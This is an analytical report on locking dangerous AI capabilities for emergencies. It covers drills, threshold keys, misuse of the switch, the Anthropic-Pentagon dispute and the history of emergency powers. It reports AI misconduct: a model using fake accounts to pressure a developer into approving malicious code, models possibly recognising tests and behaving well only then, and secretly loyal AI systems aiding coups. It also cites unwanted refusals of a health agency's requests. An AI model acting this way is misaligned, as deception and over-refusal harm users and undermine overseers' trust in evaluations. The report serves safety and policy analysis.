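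Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company discovered a fourth incident that had happened in January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that scan had flagged. This found no further cases of similar severity, but a record of the January incident had existed for about seven months before anyone noticed it. Logging an emergency test would likewise give little protection if nobody read the log for months.

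The Anthropic incidents also suggest a problem with frequent drills. If keepers unlock a model every month for practice and once every five years for an emergency, 60 of every 61 unlocks are drills. A model that can't tell a drill from an emergency would usually be right to assume it is in a drill. In a real emergency, it might then take risks with a hospital's network that it would otherwise take only in a simulation.

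A model that can recognise a drill creates the opposite problem, because it may behave well in the drill and badly in an emergency. This possibility already makes ordinary safety tests harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested. Good behaviour in a drill would be fairly strong evidence of good behaviour in an emergency if training explains the improvement, but weak evidence if the models recognised the test.

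Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also warns that some forms of context-dependent misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend but only in certain situations, may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. A declared emergency would be an unusual situation, with urgent instructions, wide permissions and few earlier examples to learn from.

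#### What outside evaluators can conclude

An independent evaluator can check a developer's reasoning, but current methods don't allow very confident conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's judgement of Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely as of July. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review but did neither.

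Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, because of examples left out of the public version.

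This is a problem for an emergency capability, which would have to be strong to be useful in a crisis. The stronger it is, the harder it is to argue that the model is too weak to do catastrophic harm. The evidence for its safety would then have to come from the alignment tests and monitoring that the reviewers found inadequate.

Greater access can help, though a reviewer who has it may still disagree with the developer about something important. For a later review, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

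The public could not check most of the reasons. METR freely published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help competitors. An emergency capability would add another reason for secrecy, because details of its strength or its lock could help a thief. Governments could send evaluators with security clearances, but everyone else would have to trust what those evaluators reported.

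Even with full access, testers would have no reliable test of behaviour. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the benchmarks.

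Outsiders may not hear about accidents in testing either. Arnold and Llerena concluded that incident-reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois arguably did not cover the Hugging Face breach. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but it excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour and requires a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore have a serious accident with an emergency capability and have no clear duty to report it.

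The people running such tests may also have less protection than ordinary customers. The AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (*'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026) that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Measuring a capability sometimes requires testing without safeguards, but this makes containment and monitoring more important.

### How often should keepers test it?

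Keepers who rarely test an emergency capability won't know whether it works, but frequent tests create more chances for theft and accidents and get people used to unlocking it. If five people spent two days on a test every month, they would have 120 person-days of access a year, six times as many as they would need for a four-day emergency. A permanent testing team would also have something close to trusted access, which the lock was supposed to avoid.

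A simple calculation shows how the two risks trade off. Let E be the number of emergencies a year and B the benefit lost if the capability fails in one of them. Let q be the chance that a test causes a serious accident or theft, and H the harm this would do. With λ and T now measured in years:

expected yearly loss = E × B × λT / 2 + q × H / T

The first part grows as tests become rarer, and the second part shrinks. The total is lowest when

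T = √(2qH / λEB)

Suppose the capability fails at the earlier rate of 0.24 a year, there is one emergency every five years, and each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going seriously wrong. If the accident would do ten times as much harm as the capability could prevent in an emergency, the best interval between tests is about eight months. If it would do 100 times as much harm, the best interval rises to about two years, and the average chance that the capability fails when needed is then above 20%.

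All of these inputs are guesses, and the calculation leaves out what the keepers learn from a test. Even so, the more dangerous a capability is to test, the less reliable we should expect it to be in an emergency. A capability for designing pathogens might be so dangerous to unlock that no sensible testing schedule could keep it ready.

The best response is to split up the test, so that the parts that people repeat often don't involve the dangerous capability.

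#### Practising the procedure

Organisers can practise most of the emergency procedure with a harmless module. They would call the switch-holders without warning, ask them to verify an invented incident, collect the approvals and load the module through the same system used for the real one. They would then end the session and check that access had closed. This would reveal missing staff, expired credentials and many software faults.

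The keepers can also confirm that the real file hasn't changed by calculating a short digital fingerprint from its contents and comparing it with an earlier one, without running the file. A matching fingerprint wouldn't show whether the module still works with a new version of the main model.

Suppose that monthly drills find 70% of failures and that only a yearly full test finds the other 30%. Using the same failure rate as before, the average chance of failure on demand is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 12%, or about 4%, compared with 12% from yearly tests alone. This still requires only one dangerous unlock a year. The 70% is a guess, but a high share seems plausible if most faults are in the people and software around the model.

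#### Using substitute tasks

For some tests, the keepers can replace a dangerous task with a safer one. A hacking model could search old versions of programs for flaws that software companies have since fixed. A biology model could predict how a virus would change, and researchers could compare its predictions with variants that later appeared in nature, without making any new virus.

These tests are useful for detecting a loss of ability, because the keepers can repeat them on each new version, but they are less useful for measuring the most a model can do. The model may have memorized the answer to a published flaw from its training data, and skill at an easy substitute may not carry over to the real task. Researchers can also choose a measure that is too loosely related to the dangerous ability, as Roland and colleagues arguably did when they tested recovery by measuring how well models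 predicted text.

Most of these tests would still require the keepers to unlock the capability, since the model couldn't perform the substitute task without it. A substitute task makes the output safer, but it doesn't stop a capable model from attacking the computers around it.

#### Isolating the full test

The full test therefore needs strong isolation. After the OpenAI incident, it would be unwise to count a restricted internet connection as isolation. It is safer to copy the necessary software onto the test computers beforehand and then disconnect them from other networks. Before the model runs, someone who didn't build the isolated system should try to break out of it. A person should also watch the test live and be able to stop it. The testers need to check the connections themselves, because the instructions in the tests where Anthropic had its accidents described an isolation that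 did not exist.

Isolation works less well for biology because the danger lies mostly in the answers, which have to leave the test computer for anyone to judge them. A few trusted specialists could read the answers and then destroy them, but they would remember what they read. They also couldn't confirm in a laboratory that a dangerous design worked without making something dangerous.

Even for hacking, the safest test is not very realistic. In an emergency, the model would need access to real networks, with real victims and perhaps an attacker who changes tactics. Testers can imitate this on isolated computers, but the better the model behaves there, the more they have to consider whether it realised it was being tested. A limited trial on a consenting company's network would be more informative, but would bring back some of the risk that isolation was meant to remove.

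When a new model version arrives, the keepers should run the full test on it. Until it passes, they can keep the old version in storage for emergency use. The old version would probably be weaker, but they would have some evidence of how it behaves.

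## Who could misuse the switch?

Anyone who can unlock an emergency capability in a crisis can also unlock it when there is no crisis. Outsiders can attack the lock, as in the reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, or the system that gives authorised people access. Phone companies have dealt with the second problem for decades, because many countries require them to build in a way for the police to listen to calls.

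### Outsiders

In January 2005, text messages from another operator stopped arriving on Vodafone's Greek mobile network. Vodafone asked Ericsson, which made its telephone exchanges, to investigate. In March Ericsson reported that someone had installed unauthorised software. The software turned out to have been copying the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister, since around the time of the Athens Olympics in August 2004.

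*The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the method largely from testimony to a Greek parliamentary inquiry. In Ericsson's system for lawful wiretaps, code in the exchange copied calls and sent the copies to the police, while separate management software recorded each authorised request. An auditor could compare the active taps with the recorded requests to find any that were unauthorised. Vodafone had not bought the management software, but an upgrade in early 2003 put the tapping code in its exchanges. The company then had a wiretapping capability it wasn't using and no proper tool for detecting its use by someone else.

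The intruders added about 6,500 lines of code, which operated the tapping function directly and kept the list of targets in a hidden part of the exchange's memory. Typing six spaces after certain harmless commands stopped the exchange from logging what they did. They were exposed only because one of their updates interfered with text messages.

The intruders got into the exchanges without stealing a police password or forging a warrant, and found the tapping function already there. They might have been skilled enough to write their own, so it's hard to say how much the built-in version helped. The clearer lesson is that an unused capability can arrive without the monitoring designed for it. A company that receives an AI model with a locked module it never expects to open could easily make the same mistake.

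People often cite the Salt Typhoon intrusions, which became public in October 2024, as a second example. Chinese hackers broke into around 80 telecoms providers in the United States and abroad. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement (2024) that the hackers stole call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, and copied some information subject to court-ordered requests.

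A 1994 US law, CALEA, requires phone companies to make such wiretaps possible. The privacy group EPIC says the hackers succeeded by exploiting the system that companies built to comply. An FBI official was more cautious in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024), saying that the hackers reached the wiretap systems but did not necessarily enter through them, and that at two companies they had explored other parts of the network first. The case is good evidence that intruders will look for a lawful access system once they are inside a network, but much weaker evidence that they got in through it.

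Attackers would also target an emergency capability and its records. A foreign intelligence service that obtains a list of FBI wiretaps learns which of its agents the FBI has noticed. An attacker who obtained a log of emergency AI sessions could learn which hospitals had asked for help and what flaws the model had found in their software.

The government's side of the system can fail too. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps, and later classified the breach as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026). TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a 'Major Incident'* (2026) linked the hackers to China.

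#### Keys under doormats

The best-known general argument against built-in access comes from fifteen computer scientists and security experts. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, opposed proposals to guarantee the police access to encrypted data, and a shorter column with Neumann (2015) as lead author sets out three objections:

1. Guaranteed access would reverse good security practice. Many systems delete each decryption key right after use, so that a thief who steals a key later can't read old messages. A system that must let the police in has to keep some way of reading them.
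2. It would make systems more complex, and each new feature can interact with others to create a flaw. Because the police would usually use the feature in secret, it would also be harder to test.
3. It would create a concentrated target, since whoever stole the access keys would be able to read everything the police could.

The first objection applies only to encryption. The second is weaker for a hosted AI model than for communications, because an emergency lock would involve a few providers, while the 2015 proposals would have affected hundreds of thousands of software developers. The third applies to an emergency lock almost unchanged.

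The column also argues that engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but that the police want data too quickly for either. An emergency capability may avoid this problem. Police request data all the time, but an emergency lock should rarely be opened, and a short wait for several key holders, like the wait for a second approver, would often be acceptable.

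Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, made a related argument in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Some American politicians wanted AI chips to contain controls to help enforce export rules, such as a way to verify a chip's location, and others had suggested remote shutdown. Nvidia replied that a built-in control would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Two agencies would each hold half of every key.

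Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to say this. China's internet regulator had summoned the company days earlier over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, and Chinese customers would be less likely to buy chips that the US government could switch off. The argument may still be right. In 2022 hackers stole two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which computers use to check that software comes from the company, and criminals used them to make malware look legitimate. But the theft also weakens Nvidia's position, because the company already depends on central secrets and has decided that their benefits justify the risk. Anyone considering an emergency capability has to weigh benefits against risk in the same way, but the potential loss is much greater.

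### Insiders and rulers

An employee with administrator rights may be able to misuse the switch without stealing anything. Some hospital staff have admitted reading records out of curiosity, and an unlocked hacking model would be much more tempting. In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone. An engineer could unlock the model during a drill, keep one exploit and sell it.

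Senior people are harder to guard against, because they can often change the rules or dismiss whoever enforces them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the most extreme version of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. They note that people who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running. If enough soldiers and officials refuse, the attempt fails. AI that could do their work would remove this check, so a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy.

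The report describes three ways this might happen. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few senior people could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to build up power until they could take control.

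An emergency capability comes closest to the last of these, because the lock is meant to make access exclusive. A strong hacking model would give large companies and government agencies little advantage over one another if they all had it, but a single switch-holder can use it against rivals, journalists or the courts. A declared emergency also gives the switch-holder a respectable reason to open the lock and keep the details secret.

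The argument depends on AI that can outperform people at a wide range of work, and on nobody else having anything comparable. A hacking module alone couldn't replace an army. Exclusive access to hacking models would also be difficult to maintain, because Anthropic and OpenAI already give strong ones to vetted customers. Smaller abuses would require much less. For example, a minister could declare a fake attack on the power grid, then use the unlocked model to read an opponent's email before an election.

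Davidson and his co-authors want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider.

Sharing the capability weakens the lock, since each additional holder is another person who could be robbed or bribed. A partial solution is to leave the capability with a few people but tell others whenever it is used. If a court, a legislative committee and a rival company all received an automatic notice of every unlock, a leader could not open the lock secretly. The notice would still arrive after the unlock, unless some recipients also had to consent first.

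### The provider

The provider of a hosted model has control over the switch even if the scheme gives it no key, because it runs the computers and trains each new version. In the United States, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested how far a government will tolerate a supplier with that kind of influence.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them do many things that ordinary customers may not, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that, for their Pentagon work, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed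 to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users.

The two sides also argued about what would happen in an emergency. According to Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Under Secretary Emil Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if its models could stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. A defence official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) a similar account. Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

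The Pentagon's complaint describes an emergency switch held by the provider, whatever Amodei said. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour, and a general would not want to spend any of that time calling the provider.

In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and the company refused. He then designated it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created mainly to guard against sabotage and spying. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts under different laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

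The federal court for the Northern District of California issued the first ruling on August 27. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic couldn't see what users typed, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it. During the case, the government stopped claiming that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might "poison" a future version. The court concluded that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

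On September 25 the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), to uphold a separate designation under a broader law passed in 2018. The majority held that the government didn't need to show that Anthropic had a bad motive, since the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company still shaped Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. It therefore accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its models as a security risk.

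In dissent, Judge Henderson read the law as covering deliberate and deceptive acts such as sabotage, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon, arguing that the California court had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

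Thayer's concern would apply more strongly to an emergency lock. Anthropic's two restrictions were promises in a contract, and the California court noted that the company had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems. A lock that opened only with the provider's key would give the provider a veto it could enforce. The appeals court's reasoning also applies to companies without such a key, since every AI developer shapes the next version of its model.

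Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force under the September ruling until a court decides otherwise.

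Government users have also run into unwanted refusals. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency. The California court found no evidence that the agency suspected malice, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

### The government

A government may be able to get a capability unlocked without holding a key. At the February meeting, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the government was threatening both to call the company a security risk and to treat its model as essential to national security (Fortune, 2026). Hegseth chose the security-risk designation, so the courts did not have to decide whether the Act would have let him force Anthropic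 to supply the unrestricted model. If it would, an official could order a provider to unlock a capability.

A government may not need legal compulsion to make a provider unlock a capability. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised the ban on contractors, but by then the ban had been public for months. A provider that doubted whether an emergency was real would have to consider the risk of similar punishment before refusing to unlock the capability.

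Other governments would want access too. The *Keys Under Doormats* column asks whether a British company whose messaging app has Chinese users would have to give the Chinese police access. An AI provider with customers in fifty countries would face a similar question once one government had access. If it refused the others, they might see the locked capability as an American weapon. If it agreed, the safety of the lock would depend on the least trustworthy government with access.

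### Dividing the switch

The best defense against these dangers is to make sure nobody can open the lock alone. A threshold key does this by mathematically dividing a secret among several holders so that, for example, any three of five can recover it, but any two learn nothing about it.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line, but it takes three to fix a parabola. Suppose the secret is the number 7. The person setting up the lock picks a random parabola that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as

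y = 7 + 3x + 2x²

and gives each holder one point on it. At x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the values of y are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three holders can work out the curve and read off its value at zero. For the first three, the sum is 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two holders can draw a parabola through their points for every possible secret, so they are no closer to the answer. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of clock arithmetic, which removes any clues that ordinary numbers would give.

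Now suppose each holder is reachable in an emergency with probability 0.9, and that over some period an attacker has a 0.05 chance of compromising any given holder, by theft, bribery or blackmail. If the holders are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are in a given state is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

where p is the chance for each one. The table gives the results for every possible threshold.

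| Holders required | Lock can open in an emergency | Attacker can open it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three of the five holders is more reliable in an emergency and harder to compromise than trusting one person, who would be reachable 90% of the time and compromised 5% of the time. Requiring all five gives excellent protection against theft but would keep the capabilities locked in four emergencies out of ten.

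These figures look good because they assume the holders fail independently. Suppose each holder still has a 5% chance of being compromised, but two of those five percentage points come from a single flaw in the phones they all use. The attacker's chance of opening a three-of-five lock rises from 0.12% to about 2%. Shared failures also reduce availability. If half of each holder's 10% chance of being unreachable comes from a network outage that would cut off all five, the lock can open 94.9% of the time instead of 99.1%.

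A shared superior is worse still, because if three of the five holders obey the same boss, an attacker who compromises the boss can open the lock. If the boss is as vulnerable as anyone else, the attacker's chance is about 5.1%, or 44 times the original figure. If the boss is the one who wants to abuse the capability, the divided key protects against misuse only if subordinates are willing to disobey. Three agencies that report to one president are effectively one holder, as are three departments of one company. The Anthropic dispute suggests that a provider under heavy government pressure may not be fully independent either.

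The calculation also leaves out the equipment and procedures around the key. The organisation that manages the internet's central address directory protects its master key with a similar scheme, in which at least three of seven officers must attend a ceremony at a secure site. In February 2020 it postponed a ceremony because a safe's lock had jammed.

What the key controls matters even more. If it decrypts a module that exists only as an encrypted file, three holders must cooperate to use the module. If it merely changes a setting on the provider's server, an administrator can change that setting without the key. Even with encryption, the provider could secretly keep a second copy or train the module again. Once three holders have assembled the key on one computer, anyone who controls that computer can copy it. Engineers can avoid this by having each holder's device do part of the decryption,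 so that the full key never exists in one place. But the decrypted module still has to run on some computer, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy the module.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has used coded locks, called permissive action links, on some of its nuclear weapons since the 1960s. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for weapons in Europe because officials worried that an allied army or a rogue unit might take one. A locked weapon will not arm without the right code, and later models disable themselves after too many wrong guesses.

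The launch procedure for land-based missiles also divides control. Each squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles has five launch centres with two officers in each, and a launch normally requires two centres to act together. This is close to a two-of-five threshold, and it makes it very hard for a few rogue officers to start a war. But all the officers answer to the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. The system is designed to make sure they obey a valid order, so it does little to restrain the president.

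The people who keep a lock may also weaken it if they fear it won't open when they need it. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had for years set the missiles' launch codes to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a wartime launch. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman. If Blair was right, the lock gave no protection. The keepers of an emergency AI capability could be tempted to do the same after a drill in which they couldn't reach enough key holders.

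A lock can also protect a stolen nuclear weapon more easily than a stolen model. A thief has to carry off a heavy object, the owner soon knows it is missing, and the lock only has to hold until soldiers get it back. Someone who steals a model's files leaves the originals in place and can make as many copies as they like. Disabling a copy after too many wrong guesses would not stop the thief, who could start again with another.

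## Have emergency powers been abused or become permanent?

Governments have kept powers in reserve for emergencies for far longer than engineers have. About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, which usually let the executive bypass the legislature or suspend some rights in a declared crisis. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) counts at least 137 countries that had a state of emergency at some point between 1985 and 2014. Nobody has comparable experience with emergency AI capabilities, so this record is some of the best evidence on what people do with a power reserved for a crisis.

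A government can abuse an emergency power by using it for another purpose, prolong it by keeping it in force after the danger has passed, or normalise it by making it routine. Normalisation lasts longest when a legislature writes the power into ordinary law. One emergency can involve all three, since a leader who keeps an old power in force still has it when a new use becomes tempting.

### Abuse: India, 1975–77

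On June 12, 1975, a court in Allahabad annulled Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's 1971 election to parliament, ruling that she had broken election law in her campaign. The Supreme Court let her stay in office during her appeal but barred her from voting in parliament. On the night of June 25, the president signed a proclamation of emergency at her request. The constitution allowed this for "internal disturbance" and required no vote beforehand. Her cabinet learned of it the next morning, after police had begun arresting her opponents and officials had cut the power to many of Delhi's newspapers.

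Gandhi's government did face some real unrest. Protests had helped bring down a state government the year before, and an opposition leader had just urged the police and army to disobey illegal orders. But the government used its new powers for much more than restoring order. In August parliament amended the constitution so that courts could not review the prime minister's election. According to an official inquiry set up after she lost power, the authorities arrested or detained about 111,000 people. Although population control had nothing to do with the declared emergency, they also sterilised more than 10 million people in two years, many of them under pressure from local officials who had quotas to fill.

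The courts did little to stop this. In April 1976 the Supreme Court ruled four to one that detainees could not challenge their detention, even if it was illegal, while the emergency lasted. The emergency ended only because Gandhi called an election for March 1977, apparently expecting to win, and lost.

### Prolongation: the United States

In the early 1970s, a group of US senators wanted to end a national emergency that President Truman had declared in December 1950 over the Korean War. The government was still using it to fight in Vietnam. Their committee found that the country was under four national emergencies. The other three dated from a banking crisis in 1933, a postal strike in 1970 and a currency crisis in 1971. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* suggests that few members of Congress had known about those three until then. The committee also found 470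 legal provisions that gave the executive extraordinary powers, and no process for ending the declarations automatically.

Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the act, a declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and each chamber must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it.

Neither rule has worked as intended, because presidents renew their own and their predecessors' emergencies. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iranian militants were holding American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents have renewed the emergency every year since. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, reported that the post-9/11 emergency was renewed again this September.

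The number of US national emergencies in force rose from 30 in February 2019, according to Aftergood's *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (2019), to 48 by August 2025, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (2025). President Trump has since declared at least three more, concerning Venezuelan oil revenue, Cuba, and the bulk-power system. He announced the third on August 26 in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). The total is now probably about 50.

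Emergencies are hard to count exactly because the status of some is unclear. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists a 1980 declaration on Iran that no president appears to have ended or renewed. Another emergency on Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late.

#### Why Congress rarely ends them

The 1976 act originally let the two chambers end an emergency by majority vote, without the president's agreement. Diamond (2026) explains in *One Emergency After Another* that the Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983. Congress must now pass a resolution that the president can veto, and it needs two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 of the 100 senators.

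Congress has also ignored the six-monthly reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) found no public record of a review between 1980 and 2005. By February 2025, members had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, but only one had become law. That resolution ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, about a month before President Biden had planned to end it.

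In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end an emergency that Trump had used to put tariffs on Canadian goods. The House passed a similar resolution by 219 to 211 in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. The votes were notable defeats for Trump because his own party controlled both chambers, but neither majority came near the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* (2026) predicted a veto.

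#### How much harm the old emergencies do

Most of the fifty emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, companies or individuals, which makes the total less alarming than it sounds. Presidents impose these sanctions under the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which requires them to declare an emergency first. Goitein (2025), a critic of broad emergency powers, says in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that Congress has largely accepted the law as a routine tool of foreign policy. By her count, presidents had made only five declarations outside it before 2019, all after sudden events such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. She found surprisingly little abuse of emergency powers, which include shutting down communications and freezing Americans' assets.

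That restraint was a habit that the law did little to enforce. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency to fund a border wall that Congress had refused to pay for, while saying "I didn't need to do this". In 2022 Biden tried to cancel student debt under emergency powers after Congress had failed to act, and the Supreme Court stopped him. Trump then declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term. In one, he treated long-standing trade deficits as an emergency and imposed tariffs on nearly every country.

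The Supreme Court struck down those tariffs in February 2026 because the 1977 law did not authorise them. The ruling did not end the emergency, and the president renewed it in March. Diamond notes that courts usually check whether an action fits the powers Congress granted, but often decline to judge whether an emergency exists. Some of the powers require only a declaration of emergency, so a court has little to check.

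### Normalisation: France, 2015–17

On the night of November 13, 2015, as terrorists were killing 130 people in and around Paris, President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a law passed in 1955 during the Algerian war. This let the interior minister confine people to their homes, and let local representatives of the national government order house searches without a judge's permission. Police carried out more than 4,000 of these searches before the emergency ended.

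The danger was real, but the government used its emergency powers in some cases that had little to do with terrorism. Before a United Nations climate conference in Paris that December, it put about two dozen environmental activists under house arrest. France's highest administrative court accepted the argument that police needed to concentrate on the terrorist threat and could not spare officers for violent protests.

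Ending the emergency was hard even for a president who wanted to. On July 14, 2016, Hollande announced that he would let it expire later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency by six months, one of six extensions in all. A leader suffers little political damage from keeping an unnecessary emergency going, but may never recover from ending one just before an attack.

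The emergency ended on November 1, 2017, two days after President Emmanuel Macron signed a new counterterrorism law. The law turned several emergency powers into ordinary ones. House arrest became an order to stay within a town or larger area and report to the police, and searches became "visits" that needed a judge's approval. Officials could also close places of worship and set up security zones around events. These measures were temporary at first, but Parliament made them permanent in July 2021.

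The government could fairly argue that the new powers were milder and let it end a harsher regime. Officials could use them only against terrorism, and police carried out far fewer searches than during the emergency. Critics could fairly reply that France ended its emergency partly by making such powers available without one. French citizens had less protection from these measures in 2022 than in early 2015, though more than in 2016.

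### Weimar Germany

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution is perhaps the most notorious emergency power. It let the president use the army and suspend basic rights if public order was in serious danger, although parliament could cancel his measures. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used it more than 130 times, both to put down attempts to overthrow the republic and to manage the economy. From 1930 President Paul von Hindenburg let chancellors without a majority govern by decree, and by 1932 decrees greatly outnumbered laws. In February 1933, after a fire at the parliament building, he signed for Adolf Hitler's government a decree that suspended basic rights and stayed in force until 1945.

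Historians disagree about how much Article 48 contributed to the Weimar Republic's collapse. Karl Dietrich Bracher argued that the turn to rule by decree in 1930 began the republic's dissolution and let the parties avoid responsibility. Werner Conze thought the parties had already failed, and saw government by decree as an attempt to rescue the state. Mass unemployment and hostile elites would have threatened the republic under any constitution. Hitler gained the power to legislate alone through a separate law, which parliament passed under heavy intimidation in March 1933. Article 48 probably made the collapse easier, but it is hard to believe the republic would have been safe without it.

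### What the statistics show

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often emergencies go wrong, because historians write less about the ones that ended on time. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) compiled 853 declarations and checked whether each government had followed its constitution. They classed 115, or about 13%, as unlawful, and found that autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate their constitutions.

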